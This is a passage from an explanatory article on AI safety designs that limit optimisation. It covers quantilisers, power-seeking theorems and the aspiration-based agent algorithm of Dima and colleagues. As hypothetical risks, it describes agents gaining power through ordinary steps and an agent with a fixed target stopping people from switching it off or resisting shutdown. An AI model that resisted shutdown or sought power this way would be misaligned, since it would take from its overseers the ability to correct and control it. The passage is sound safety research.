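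Turner and Tadepalli's broader theorem applies to any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. It doesn't cover a quantiliser with a human base either, because that quantiliser also depends on how often people choose each option.

A quantiliser with a human base distribution can limit forms of power-seeking that people rarely attempt, as long as q is much larger than the probability of those forms under the base distribution. It won't limit common forms, such as earning money, making allies and avoiding danger, which may be harmless in one person but dangerous in an agent that works much faster or runs as thousands of copies. Repeated selection also weakens the protection, because an agent could gain power through a series of steps that are each fairly ordinary.

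Turner and Tadepalli expect better learning algorithms to show stronger tendencies to seek options. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, never learned to leave the first room of the game Montezuma's Revenge, so no change to the rewards could make it seek the options outside that room. A method that explores well can learn to reach those options, and many reward functions then favour leaving. More capable quantilisers probably show stronger tendencies too, because an agent that can't predict which plans would gain it resources can't rank those plans highly.

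### Aiming for a target

Satisficing sets only a minimum, so an agent that has to earn at least $50 may still pick a plan that earns a million. Aspiration-based agents can have a maximum as well. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) gives an algorithm for them. The designer names one or more quantities and a range of acceptable average totals. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each, so an agent that bought 1,000 pieces would fail.

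With a single quantity and an exact target, the algorithm works like this:

1. Work backwards from the end of the task to find the lowest and highest average total that can follow each action.
2. Pick a candidate action by any method, and give it a target as close to the current one as its range allows.
3. If that target is too high or too low, find a second action that errs in the other direction, and randomise between the two so that their targets average out correctly.
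4. Carry out the chosen action, convert its target into one for the new state, and repeat.

Suppose the target is 5 and one action can lead to average totals between 6 and 10. The algorithm gives that action a target of 6. If another action can lead to average totals between 1 and 4, it gets a target of 4, and the agent chooses between the two actions with equal probability.

Dima and colleagues prove that the average totals will fall in the acceptable range if some policy can achieve this and the agent's model of the world is correct. The proof covers tasks with finitely many states in which the agent never returns to an earlier state. Most of the preparation takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions, far less than ranking whole policies would take. The algorithm also needs reference policies, one more than the number of quantities. The researchers couldn't prove how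 long it takes to find them, but in random test environments the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities.

Unlike a quantiliser, an aspiration-based agent doesn't need a base distribution, but it also has no limit on how much more likely a harmful option can become. Its guarantee covers only the average of the quantities the designer chose to measure, which are still proxies.

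In the earlier list, each option's true value equals its score rank, except that the top 5 per cent are worthless. If the target is an average score of 0.8, an agent can meet it by always picking options near rank 0.8, which gives a true value of about 0.8. An agent that picks half its options near rank 0.6 and half near rank 1 also meets the target, but its true value averages only 0.3.

The design therefore depends heavily on how the agent picks among the many ways to meet its target. Dima and colleagues suggest criteria such as low variance, staying close to a default policy learned from people, and avoiding states from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable. They advise against strictly minimising any of these measures, since that would be another form of optimisation, and propose softmax weights instead. They haven't shown that agents built this way behave more safely.

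Critics of the approach argue that conflicting goals are the real danger, whether or not an agent maximises. An agent that has to make a fixed number of paperclips may still stop people from switching it off, because it couldn't then reach that number. Supporters accept that a limited target isn't enough for safety, but reply that designers can also ask for a probability of success well below 100 per cent, so that the agent gains nothing by removing every remaining risk to its plan.

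How much this helps depends on how difficult the task is. Suppose the designers ask for a success rate between 90 and 95 per cent. If ordinary methods succeed 92 per cent of the time, the agent can meet the target without interfering with anyone. If they succeed only 60 per cent of the time, the agent needs a more drastic plan, which might involve resisting shutdown.
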